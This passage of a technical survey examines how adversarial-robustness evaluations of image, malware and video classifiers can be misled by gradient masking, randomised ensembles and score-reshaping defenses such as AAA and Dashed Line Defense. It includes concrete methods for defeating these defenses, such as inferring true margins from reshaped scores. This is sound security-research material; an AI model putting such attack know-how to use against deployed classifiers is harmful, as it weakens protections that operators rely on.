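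AutoAttack's design makes the combined failure easier to overlook. According to Boytsov and colleagues, when the package detects a randomised model, it prints a warning that is easy to miss and suggests its version for randomised defenses. That version contains only the APGD attacks, so an evaluator who follows the suggestion runs no gradient-free attack. Croce and Hein included an averaging form of Square Attack in their own tests of randomised defenses, and Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack themselves.

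A model can also be random by accident. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and software normally disables it afterward. If the evaluator leaves a PyTorch model in training mode, dropout stays on and the model behaves like a random ensemble.

### Adversarially trained backbones

The most extreme result came from putting the front end before an adversarially trained backbone. The next table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8, first after AutoAttack's gradient attacks and then after Square Attack was run on the images that survived them. The transfer attack ran APGD on the backbone alone and passed the resulting images to the complete model, which again works because the front end changes little.

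| ε in training | Model | Unaltered | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Single | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 2 | Ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4 | Single | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 4 | Ensemble | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8 | Single | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| 8 | Ensemble | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

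At ε = 2, the ensemble appeared to have 90.8% robust accuracy, but its true robust accuracy was at most 18.2%. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time had 71.1%, so the ensemble's apparent accuracy would have ranked it first by almost 20 points if RobustBench accepted randomised models.

After the gradient attacks had finished, Square Attack broke only 8 more of the 500 images (1.6%). That gap exceeds the 0.2 points that trigger AutoAttack's warning about unreliable results, but it is too small to suggest an error of more than 70 points. On a randomised model, a gap that small could also come from chance.

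Even on the single models, Square Attack left accuracy 17 to 26 points higher than the transfer attack did. Carlini and colleagues had recommended the transfer attack in 2019 for defenses that add layers to an existing model. The evaluator attacks the model without those layers and checks whether the resulting examples also fool the defended model.

### How noise spoils a finite difference

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe Square Attack as unaffected by gradient masking because it uses no local gradient information. This held for the single CIFAR-10 models. Randomness harms an attack differently, by making its comparisons between scores unreliable, and the damage to a finite-difference attack is easy to calculate.

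Suppose that each score a model returns is its average score for that image plus a random error with standard deviation s, drawn afresh for each query. A two-sided difference subtracts one score from another, which makes the error √2 times larger, and then divides by 2δ. The error in the estimated slope therefore has a standard deviation of

√2 · s / 2δ = s / (√2 · δ)

Averaging n independent differences divides this error by √n. With s = 1 and SPSA's usual step of δ = 0.01, one difference has an error of about 71, and averaging over the 8,192 directions that Uesato and colleagues used reduces it to about 0.78.

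An error of 0.78 has to be compared with the size of the slopes. Suppose that moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in their best directions by the full budget of 8/255 would lower the margin by 10, and that all the slopes are the same size. Each slope is then about 0.1, which is 10 divided by 3,072 × 8/255. The error is more than seven times the slope, so the estimate has the right sign for only about 55% of the values. Without the random errors, the same number of directions gave the right sign for about 95%. The attack would need about 1.3 million directions per step to get close to that level again.

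Steeper slopes make the attack easier. If a budget of 1 could lower the margin by 10, the slopes would be eight times as large and about 81% of the signs would be right. So noise protects a model better if the model is already fairly robust.

In a random ensemble, the error comes from differences between the models. Suppose the three models give an image margins of 9, 10 and 11, and a small change to the image does not affect any of them. If the third model evaluates the first probe and the first model evaluates the second, the estimated slope is (11 − 9) / 0.02 = 100, although the true slope is zero. PGD avoids this error because it uses the exact gradient of one randomly chosen model, and a constant difference between two models' scores does not affect their derivatives.

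A larger δ reduces the error proportionally, but the estimate captures less of the loss's fine detail. With δ equal to the full budget of 8/255, as in the attack on k-WTA networks, the error for 8,192 directions falls from 0.78 to 0.25.

Some defenses deliberately add noise to the scores. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) found that noise with a variance of 0.0001 stopped ZOO and another score-based attack, with no loss of accuracy. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, but ZOO's usual step is 0.0001, so each estimated slope has an error of about 71 if the noise passes into ZOO's loss unchanged. Averaging over the noise did not make these attacks more successful, which is not surprising, since 100 repeats cut the error only by a factor of ten. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) reports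 a similar result for its own defense against a later version of ZOO that repeated its queries.

An attacker with the model's weights does much better. *Output Randomization* (2021) tested Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, averaging over 10, 50 and 100 samples, and found that averaging overcame the defense. The gradient attack does not divide by a tiny δ, so the noise stays small.

### How noise misleads a random search

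Square Attack does not estimate gradients, but noise also interferes with its rule of keeping a square only if the margin falls. It compares each new margin with the lowest so far, which on a randomised model may be low by chance.

In the earlier ensemble with margins of 9, 10 and 11, the attack stores 9 as soon as the first model is sampled. If the next square lowers all three margins by 0.5, the attack keeps it only if the first model is sampled again and returns 8.5, because the other two would return 9.5 and 10.5. It therefore rejects this improvement two times out of three. A square that lowers the first model's margin by 0.5 and raises the other two by 2 is worse on average but just as likely to be kept, so the search drifts towards an image that fools only the first model.

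With Gaussian noise, the stored margin keeps falling even when the images get no better. If s = 1, the lowest of 1,000 margins for equally good images will typically be about 3.2 below the true average. A square that lowers the margin by 0.5 then beats the stored value only about once in 300 tries, so the attack almost stops without having converged.

Rescoring the current image before each comparison removes the stale value but doubles the number of queries. The attack would then keep an improvement of 0.5 about 64% of the time and an equally large change for the worse 36% of the time. Averaging 20 queries for each image raises the chance of keeping the improvement to about 94%. An improvement of 0.05 needs 100 times as many queries for the same reliability, and most improvements late in the search are small. The ensemble results in the table come from the ordinary Square Attack, so they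 do not show how much averaging would have helped.

Lucky draws also affect the final count of successes. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may return an image that the model usually classifies correctly. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) tested defenses that use a random process to clean an image before classifying it. Checking each adversarial example with a single random cleaning gave very unstable results, even when the attack had averaged 20 gradients per step. Rechecking the examples from an earlier attack gave a substantially higher robust accuracy than was originally reported. Too few random draws can therefore make a defense look weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

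### Attacking a randomised model

The evaluator normally controls the defended model and can remove much of the noise instead of averaging it away. To do this, the evaluator resets the seed, the starting number that determines the software's random choices, so that the same model scores both probes in a pair. The difference between the models' scores then cancels. Changing the seed between pairs averages the slopes over all the models. An attacker who can only send queries to someone else's server cannot reset the seed.

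For an ensemble of three, an even simpler solution is for the evaluator to query all three models on every image and average their margins. This removes the noise but takes three times the computation. Square Attack nearly always succeeded on the single CIFAR-10 models, so it would probably do well against this average too, but Boytsov and colleagues do not report such a test.

Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness first, which also helps show why an attack failed. Once the attack works, they suggest bringing the randomness back gradually and checking that the success rate falls. Attacking a single model from the CIFAR-10 ensemble would have exposed both problems. PGD would still have left about 88% accuracy, so randomness was not what stopped it, and Square Attack would have left about 1%.

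Averaging gradients with EOT works only if the individual gradients are useful. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) re-examined "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that combines a model's intermediate results at several noisy image resolutions. Its randomness and its method of combining the results severely masked the gradients, although the gradients looked convincing because attacks on the model produced changes that resembled the target class. Standard adaptive techniques reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

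Averaging gradients across an ensemble can fail even when each model's gradient is usable. If raising a pixel value fools one model and lowering it fools another, the two gradients may cancel and give the attack no direction. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, argue that the adaptive form of PGD used on ensembles that pick one classifier at random is a poor test of their robustness. They designed an attack specifically for these ensembles. Under it, a pair of classifiers that had seemed to gain 15 percentage points of robustness on CIFAR-10 turned out to have lost 20.

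Researchers still disagree about how much the attacker should know about the random choices. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the robust accuracy of diffusion-based cleaning dropped to 16.8% in a test where the attacker controlled the randomness. Carlini and colleagues let a defense keep fresh random draws secret, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. By that standard, an attacker who knows each draw in advance is stronger than the one the defense has to resist. An evaluator can still search with the randomness fixed, but should count an image as adversarial only if it also fools the model on new draws.

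## Defenses built to mislead query attacks

Boytsov and colleagues stopped query attacks to expose a weakness in testing, while other researchers disrupt them to protect models that outsiders can query.

### The attacker these defenses assume

A company that offers a classifier online usually keeps the weights private and returns scores or labels. The defenses in this section assume an attacker who sees only those outputs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, treat stopping such an attacker as a separate goal from worst-case robustness, which means having few adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. A defense against queries may leave every adversarial example in place and only make them harder to find, so its success depends on the attacker's method, knowledge and number of queries.

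Some designers assume an even more limited attacker. In *Divergent Twins Fencing*, Farshadfar, Sadeghzadeh Mesgar and Jalili (2025) assume that the attacker has a limited number of queries and cannot train a substitute model. Their defense alternates between two models trained to disagree on slightly noisy images, so a finite difference may mix the outputs of both.

### Small random input noise

Query attacks rely on each score belonging to the exact image that the attacker submitted. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, add a little random noise to every image before classifying it, so each score belongs to a slightly different image. They tested this against eight attacks and report that it neutralises most of them with little loss of accuracy or speed.

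Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the protection depends on ν/μ, the ratio of the size of the defender's noise to the size of the attacker's probe. This ratio determines how badly the noise corrupts each comparison. Their bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². Noise of 0.02 multiplies the bound by about 860 against a probe of 0.001, but by only about 15 against a probe of 0.01.

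However, this is an upper bound on the number of queries the attacker could need, so it does not prove that the attacker needs that many. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense*, a later proposal, that a defense requires a lower bound.

Wider probes help the attacker here, as they do against a random ensemble. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when the noise and the probe were both 0.01. They also found that, with noise of 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten queries per image cut Square Attack's failure rate from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 35% to 17% on ImageNet. They conclude that averaging has a limited effect. This fits NES better than Square Attack, since NES's failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 48% to 34% even with ten times as many queries.

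They then tuned the probe size and the averaging separately for each attack. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, Square Attack failed on 2% of images against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network without noise and 12% with it. The noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.6% to 93.6%. Noise helped an adversarially trained network more, with a larger amount raising the attack's failure rate from 50% to 73%.

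Their main evaluation covers seven query attacks and no gradient attack. An attacker with the weights could average gradients over the noise, as EOT does, and would probably succeed because the ordinary network has no robustness of its own.

### Reshaping the scores

Chen and colleagues' defense, called AAA, leaves the image and the model alone and adjusts the logits afterwards. Square Attack keeps a change only if the margin falls, so AAA makes the reported margin rise while the true margin falls. It cannot do this everywhere, because the reported scores must still change label at the right point and be of some use to ordinary customers. It therefore divides the margin into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverses the slope inside each one. If L is the true margin and m is the middle of its interval, the linear version aims for

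reported margin = 2m − L

Between 0 and 6, AAA reflects the true margin around 3, so it reports 5 as 1, 4 as 2 and 1 as 5. An attack that has reached a true margin of 5 will reject every smaller positive margin, because AAA reports each of them as larger than 1. It can succeed only if a single change takes the margin below zero. A second version replaces the zigzag with a sine wave to hide the sudden jumps between intervals. Both versions also adjust the logits so that the top probability matches the model's accuracy more closely.

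After 2,500 queries of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy was 0.09% for the undefended network, 49.15% with random input noise, 67.44% with adversarial training, and 80.59% with linear AAA. On an ImageNet network at ε = 4, AAA raised accuracy under the same attack from 9.25% to 62.51%.

The 80.59% is almost no evidence of robustness. AAA changes hardly any labels, so nearly every image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. The defended network's true robust accuracy is therefore about 0.1% at most, roughly 80 percentage points below its accuracy under Square Attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not help against an attacker who knows the whole model, and that it would raise the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack "in an undesirable manner". Their main experiments include no gradient attack.

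An attacker who knows about the reversed slope can search for rising margins instead. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries per image. Accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31% for the linear version but only from 78.34% to 76.41% for the sine version, so they recommend the sine version for defending against adaptive attackers.

A hundred queries were too few to judge the defense. Fu and colleagues allowed 2,500 on ImageNet and alternated between lowering and raising the reported margin, switching direction after 23 tries in a row without improvement. On one network, this reduced accuracy from 73.4% to 22.2% for the linear version and from 52.4% to 36.8% for the sine version.

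### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that any smooth stretch of the reported margin gives an attacker a reliable direction. Their own method, published in February 2026, cuts each interval into narrow stripes that alternate between two lines. If b is the start of the interval and h is a constant, the lines are

high: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

low: b + hτ − h(L − b)

With their settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the high line in the interval from 0 to 6 is 1.8 + 0.7L and the low line is 1.8 − 0.3L. Each stripe is 0.12 wide. Some reported values are:

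| True margin | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | high | low | high | low | low |
| Reported margin | 5.37 | 0.30 | 5.23 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

An attack that moves from 5.1 to 5.0 gets a reported margin of 0.30 and accepts the step. Every further improvement within the interval then looks worse, so the attack is stuck. If it switches to raising the reported margin, it soon reaches the high line, where a higher reported margin means a higher true margin.

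The formal argument concerns a randomised version, which picks the high line with probability p at each query. Suppose that the true margin starts at τ or more and that no single step changes it by as much as c. An attack that accepts only lower reports must then pass through at least ⌊(τ − c)/c⌋ intermediate images, where the brackets mean rounding down. If any of these falls on the low line, the attack is trapped. Its chance of success, even with unlimited queries, is therefore at most

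p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the exponent is 11 and the chance is at most 1 in 2,048. With c = 2, the exponent is 2 and the chance is at most 1 in 4. The small-step case does not describe Square Attack, which takes large steps and succeeded on 27.7% of images against the deployed defense on one network.

A second theorem gives a minimum expected number of reversals for the attack that reverses direction. With c = 0.5, the minimum is 5. At 23 failed tries per reversal, that is about 115 of the 2,500 queries, so the theorem does not rule out a successful attack.

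Fu and colleagues do not deploy the randomised version because an attacker can repeat a query until two different margins appear. The larger one lies on the high line and follows the true margin. Fu and colleagues give the expected number of queries for p = 0.5 as five, but it is three, the same as for tossing a fair coin until both sides have come up.

The deployed version has a similar weakness that their tests do not cover. Reports from the low line never exceed b + hτ, and reports from the high line never fall below it. An attacker who knows τ and h can tell which line a report came from and solve for the true margin. For example, a report of 0.30 is below 1.8, so it comes from the low line, and L = (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. This takes no extra queries, and Square Attack could then run on the true margins as if there were no defense. An attacker who did not know the two constants would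 have to estimate them first.

The experiments used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per network, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. Besides the standard and reversing attacks, Fu and colleagues tried accepting half of all worse candidates, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates with a probability that falls over time. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50, with input noise of 0.02 in the second column.

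| Square Attack variant | No defense | Input noise | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Accepts half of worse candidates | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |

Fu and colleagues take the lowest figure in each column as the worst case. By that measure their defense leads on all three networks, with 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4%.

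Simulated annealing is a poor attack. It left 58.1% accuracy even on the undefended network, so the 60.9% with Dashed Line Defense mostly reflects the attack's weakness. Dashed Line Defense never changes a label, so every image that fooled the undefended network also fools the defended one, and the true robust accuracy on these images is at most 1.6%. Fu and colleagues report no gradient attack.

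### Gradient Confusion

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (October 2026) try to control the direction an attacker infers from the scores. For each query, their wrapper computes the model's Jacobian, the derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value. It uses the Jacobian to choose new probabilities whose implied margin gradient points as far as possible from the true one. The new probabilities must keep the same top class and differ from the originals by at most 0.5 in total. Solving this exactly is impractical, so the method assumes the wrapper leaves the Jacobian unchanged, and on ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 classes.

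The evaluation used four attacks with a limit of 1,000 queries: Bandits, Square Attack, SignHunter and BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels. On a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the defense cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71% and SignHunter's from 98.97% to 14.53%. On an ImageNet vision transformer, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, but AAA reduced it further, to 26.74%. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change.

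During 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the exposed direction was on average 25° to 28° away from the direction without the defense, a smaller misalignment than the name implies. By Javeri and colleagues' formula, a 28° error gives a small random step the wrong sign about 16% of the time, which would slow an attack but not stop it. They say their angle measurements do not establish why the defense succeeded.

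One adaptive attack averaged ten queries per image. The other was Pendulum, which *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) introduced against AAA and which reverses direction when progress stalls. They succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of images with the vision transformer, respectively, both below the ordinary Square Attack's 33.83%, assuming the same ℓ∞ budget. Averaging could not have helped, because the defense is deterministic and returns the same scores for a repeated query. So neither attack tested the defense's particular design.

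Javeri and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness, even against "sophisticated adaptive attacks", and a proof that their defense slows gradient estimation. The proof again raises only an upper bound on the attacker's error, so the error could still be small. They report that the defense adds about 15% to inference time. It also makes the scores less accurate, with an average total change of 0.58 on ImageNet, compared with 0.28 for AAA. They report no label-only attacks and no gradient attacks by an attacker who has the weights.

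### Why label-only attacks still work

AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion all try to keep the predicted label unchanged, so label-only attacks such as the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and RayS work as well as they do on the undefended model, except on the few images whose label AAA changes. Fu and colleagues therefore place label-only attacks outside the scope of their method. Input noise can disrupt these attacks by flipping labels near the decision boundary, where they make most of their queries.

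Chen and colleagues reply that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, and that attackers have no reason to use them when a service returns scores. But attackers do have a reason if attacks on the scores fail. Chen and colleagues report 92.63% accuracy for AAA at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, after 2,500 queries of Square Attack. With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.21 on undefended CIFAR-10 networks. If the AAA network resembles those networks, HopSkipJump would break more than half of the images within the 0.5 budget using the same 5,000 queries.

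### What a failed query attack can tell an evaluator

These defenses are designed to make gradient-free attacks fail, just as k-WTA is designed to make gradient attacks fail. A failed gradient-free attack is therefore little evidence of robustness unless a well-built gradient attack fails too. If the gradient attack succeeds, its adversarial examples show that the defense is vulnerable.

Gradient attacks and Square Attack may fail for the same reason. AutoAttack's gradient attacks would differentiate through the same reshaped scores that mislead Square Attack, so AAA could raise the robust accuracy measured under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. The suite prints its warning only when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, so the warning may not appear. An evaluator should therefore use the transfer attack that Carlini and colleagues recommend for added layers, which here means running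 PGD on the model without the score-processing step. If a defense preserves every label, the model has exactly the same robust accuracy with and without that step.

### Whether query access is a fair assumption

Defenders argue that real attackers rarely have the weights, so results under white-box attack exaggerate the danger. Chen and colleagues add that real attackers do not know which defense they face, and that finding out takes queries and effort. In their comparison, adversarial training, the usual alternative, reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.78% to 87.02%, while AAA did not reduce it.

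Input noise and score reshaping are reasonable ways to make a private model harder to attack. They take little computation, and an operator can add them to a model that is already robust. Adding AAA to the adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under Square Attack from 67.44% to 80.13%.

The assumption is weaker where it concerns what the attacker knows. To use the reversing attack, an attacker only needs to notice that progress has stalled, and once a defense is public, anyone can design an attack for it. Attackers can also train substitute models on the network's answers. QueryNet, which trains three such models, reduced the accuracy of the network with AAA to 49.63% in 2,500 queries. Returning only labels would stop score-based attacks completely, but it would also deprive honest users of confidence scores, which AAA still provides.

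None of this shows that the models are robust. Chen and colleagues list 80.59% for AAA beside 67.44% for adversarial training, but only adversarial training tries to remove adversarial examples. AAA's advantage disappears if the weights leak or the attacker switches to an attack that uses only predicted labels.

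## Adversarial training: a defense on which the cross-check finds no masking

Adversarial training is meant to reduce the number of adversarial examples, whereas defenses with unusable gradients only make them harder to find. Most evidence of its robustness comes from PGD, so evaluators have also tested it with gradient-free attacks. On the standard version of adversarial training for CIFAR-10, these attacks found few adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

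### Why it could still mask gradients

Ordinary training aims to minimize the average loss on the training images. The method of Mądry and colleagues is designed to minimize the adversarial risk L, which is the average worst-case loss. Calculating L exactly is intractable, so the method runs PGD on each batch of training images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images that PGD finds. Training therefore lowers only the measured risk L̂(PGD), which is L minus the network's obscurity to PGD.

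The measured risk falls if the network becomes more robust or if PGD becomes worse at attacking it. A network with a true risk of 0.6 and no obscurity has the same measured risk as one with a true risk of 1.0 and an obscurity of 0.4, so training on the measured risk does not favor the more robust one.

Some adversarially trained networks do have masked gradients. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a single-step attack masked the gradients unless the attack began from a random point. The k-WTA networks and the front-end models still had misleading gradients after training against multi-step PGD.

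Uesato and colleagues did not expect masking in standard adversarial training, which adds no non-differentiable step. They tested for it anyway, because a network can learn a loss surface so uneven that a finite step gives a better direction than the exact gradient. Athalye and colleagues also judged that the method does not cause obfuscated gradients. Their gradient attacks succeeded on some images but did not contradict the published accuracy, and Mądry and colleagues had already run all the tests that Athalye's group recommends for detecting unusable gradients.

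### The 2018 test

Uesato and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network by the method of Mądry and colleagues and attacked it at ε = 8. PGD left 47% accuracy and SPSA left 51%. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images, or two images in their sample of 1,000. These three numbers determine how the two attacks overlap:

| | SPSA succeeded | SPSA failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD succeeded | 48.8% | 4.2% | 53% |
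| PGD failed | 0.2% | 46.8% | 47% |
| Total | 49% | 51% | 100% |

Counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail lowers the accuracy from 47% under PGD alone to 46.8%. PGD succeeded on nearly every image that SPSA did, plus another 4.2% of the images.

The table does not show how close the attacks came on the 46.8% of images that neither could break. If PGD had been getting stuck, SPSA might have reached much lower margins on those images without changing the label. Uesato and colleagues therefore compared the attacks' final margins on each image. The margins were similar on almost every image, and SPSA did significantly better on only a few.

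They call the result "far from conclusive". It adds to the finding that PGD runs from many random starting points reach similar losses, and to earlier work showing that PGD is close to optimal on small networks.

### Later tests

Other researchers have since run different gradient-free attacks on adversarially trained networks. The table compares accuracy under each attack with accuracy under the strongest single gradient attack in the same test. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 networks trained by the standard method. The last three are for the networks without front ends that Boytsov and colleagues used as a baseline.

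| Gradient-free attack | Accuracy under gradient attack | Accuracy under gradient-free attack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 47% | 51% | 4 |
| RayS | 50.6% | 54.0% | 3.4 |
| Square Attack | 44.3% | 53.1% | 8.8 |
| Finite-difference PGD | 42% | 53% | 11 |
| Finite-difference PGD | 53% | 62% | 9 |
| Finite-difference PGD | 52% | 65% | 13 |

In every comparison, the gradient-free attack was weaker by 3 to 13 points. That range is a rough guide to the gap an evaluator can expect when gradients work. In the Square Attack test, the four AutoAttack components together left 44.04% robust accuracy, and the best single gradient attack left 44.28%. Square Attack therefore broke at most 0.24% of the test images beyond those the best gradient attack broke, close to the 0.2% for SPSA.

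The cross-check did not show that the original PGD figure was accurate, because running a gradient-free attack weaker than PGD cannot rule out a stronger gradient attack. AutoAttack found the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to be three points lower than claimed, almost entirely through better gradient attacks.

The pattern does not hold for all adversarial training. Gradient-free attacks beat PGD on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, and RayS beat it on the three newer CIFAR-10 variants, so each new training method needs its own check.

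### Rules for reading a cross-check

According to Carlini and colleagues, a gradient-free attack should almost always do worse on average than a gradient attack, and it should succeed on very few inputs where the gradient attack fails. They treat a gradient attack that performs worse than a gradient-free one as strong evidence of masking. They also recommend running at least one score-based and one label-only attack.

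Comparing the attacks' average success rates is not enough. Suppose an evaluator runs PGD and a score-based attack against two models, using ten images that both models classify correctly when not attacked. A cross marks a successful attack.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, PGD | × | × | × | × | × | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
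| Model A, score-based | × | × | × | × | × | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| Model B, PGD | × | × | × | × | × | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| Model B, score-based | – | – | – | × | × | × | × | × | – | – | 50% |

All four averages are 50%. On model A, PGD and the score-based attack succeed on the same five images, so the score-based attack adds nothing. On model B, the score-based attack also succeeds on images 6, 7 and 8, which PGD missed. Only images 9 and 10 survive both attacks, so model B's robust accuracy is at most 20%.

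If the score-based attack had also failed on image 8, accuracy would have been 60% under that attack and 50% under PGD. That is the expected order, so an evaluator who looked only at averages would have seen no problem. But PGD would still have missed images 6 and 7, and the combined accuracy would have been 30%.

This is why Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to combine attacks input by input. They add that the combined accuracy is often very close to the accuracy under the strongest single attack, as it was in the 2018 test. When the two differ, an evaluator should check whether the inputs that only the gradient-free attack broke have anything in common, and find out why the gradient attack failed on them.

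The guide describes the items on its checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and says that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy all of them. Some of the strongest known defenses, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not meet every item.

### Related warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of unusable gradients, one of which is that a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack. The table gives a follow-up for each sign, most of them from Carlini and colleagues.

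| Sign | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| One large gradient step beats many small ones | Plot the loss at each step and try a smaller step size, because the longer attack is probably stuck at a local optimum |
| A gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack | Examine the inputs that only the gradient-free attack broke |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses | Try a few hundred thousand random points on about a hundred inputs, starting far from the original and moving closer after each success |
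| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Plot accuracy against the budget |
| An attack with no limit does not always succeed | Fix the attack before reporting any result |

The standard CIFAR-10 network behaves as expected on the first test, since twenty gradient steps lowered its accuracy more than one step did. Athalye and colleagues caution that the five signs may not identify every case of masking.

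### What a win and a loss each show

When a gradient-free attack finds adversarial examples on inputs where a gradient attack failed, the evaluator can verify them directly, which shows that the gradient attack was inadequate on those inputs. The cause may be masking, but it may also be too few steps, a poor choice of loss or limited numerical precision, as in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. The evaluator should then repair the gradient attack, because the repaired attack will often find more adversarial examples than the gradient-free one.

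A loss is harder to interpret because it can happen whether or not the gradients are masked. Its value depends on how likely the gradient-free attack would be to win if they were. Call that probability s. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks masking is as likely as not, and that a gradient-free attack always loses when the gradients work. After a loss, the probability of masking is

(1 − s) / [ (1 − s) + 1 ]

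With s = 0.9, a loss reduces the probability of masking from 50% to about 9%. With s = 0.2, the probability falls only to 44%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from the test.

Nobody knows s exactly, but it is small for any attack that fails even on an undefended network. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the iterations to check that an attack has converged, and trying any new attack on models known to be insecure or deliberately built to be. The 2018 test does well on the second check, because SPSA had already broken JPEG compression and PixelDefend.

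Even a strong attack has a low s against some defenses, such as the random ensemble of front-end models, on which both kinds of attack failed.

### A malware classifier

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, use the cross-check to argue that their defense does not mask gradients. Their classifier reads 2,381 features of a Windows program. The defense estimates the classifier's uncertainty by running it ten times with dropout on. It then rounds the features more coarsely when uncertainty is high, and combines the prediction with a second one based on raw features of the file. The defense therefore uses both randomness and rounding, which are known causes of unusable gradients.

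The table gives the share of attacks that evaded detection. The paper lists results on the undefended classifier only for the ordinary gradient attacks.

| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 68.4% | 31.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 71.6% | 35.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 72.6% | 37.2% |
| Auto-PGD | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| BPDA with EOT | – | 31.5% |
| Square Attack | – | 24.3% |
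| HopSkipJump | – | 18.7% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that the consistency of these results "indicates genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". The gradient-free attacks did do worse than the gradient-based ones, as they should if the gradients are usable. But the model is randomised, which is a common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail. Square Attack had at most 5,000 queries and HopSkipJump 3,000, and without results on the undefended classifier, we cannot tell whether either attack could break even that classifier within those limits. The value of s could be very low.

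Other results in the table suggest that the gradient attacks were weak too. BPDA with EOT was the only attack adapted to the defense, yet it did worse than ordinary PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. An adaptive attack should be the strongest, so this one probably needed more than its maximum of 50 queries. Auto-PGD did no better than a single gradient step, although the paper does not give the Auto-PGD budget needed for an exact comparison. The paper attributes the defense's strength against the Carlini–Wagner attack to "the gradient disruption caused by our adaptive quantization mechanism", which describes masking.

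The paper also reports only averages, so the combined success rate of Square Attack and PGD could be anywhere from 35.2%, if one broke only programs the other also broke, to 59.5%, if they broke entirely different ones. The defense may provide some robustness, but these tests cannot distinguish that from masking.

### A video anomaly detector

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) cross-check a defense that is a form of adversarial training. Their model scores how abnormal each frame of a surveillance video looks. They first train it on labels for whole videos and use it to guess labels for shorter segments. They then train it with ten-step PGD on those segments and on artificial anomalies whose labels they know exactly.

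They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results on three datasets, with a perturbation budget of 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale for PGD and AutoAttack.

| Attack | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| NES | 84.2% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
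| Bandits | 83.5% | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 77.2% | 78.7% | 76.2% |
| AutoAttack, adapted | 73.1% | 72.1% | 74.7% |

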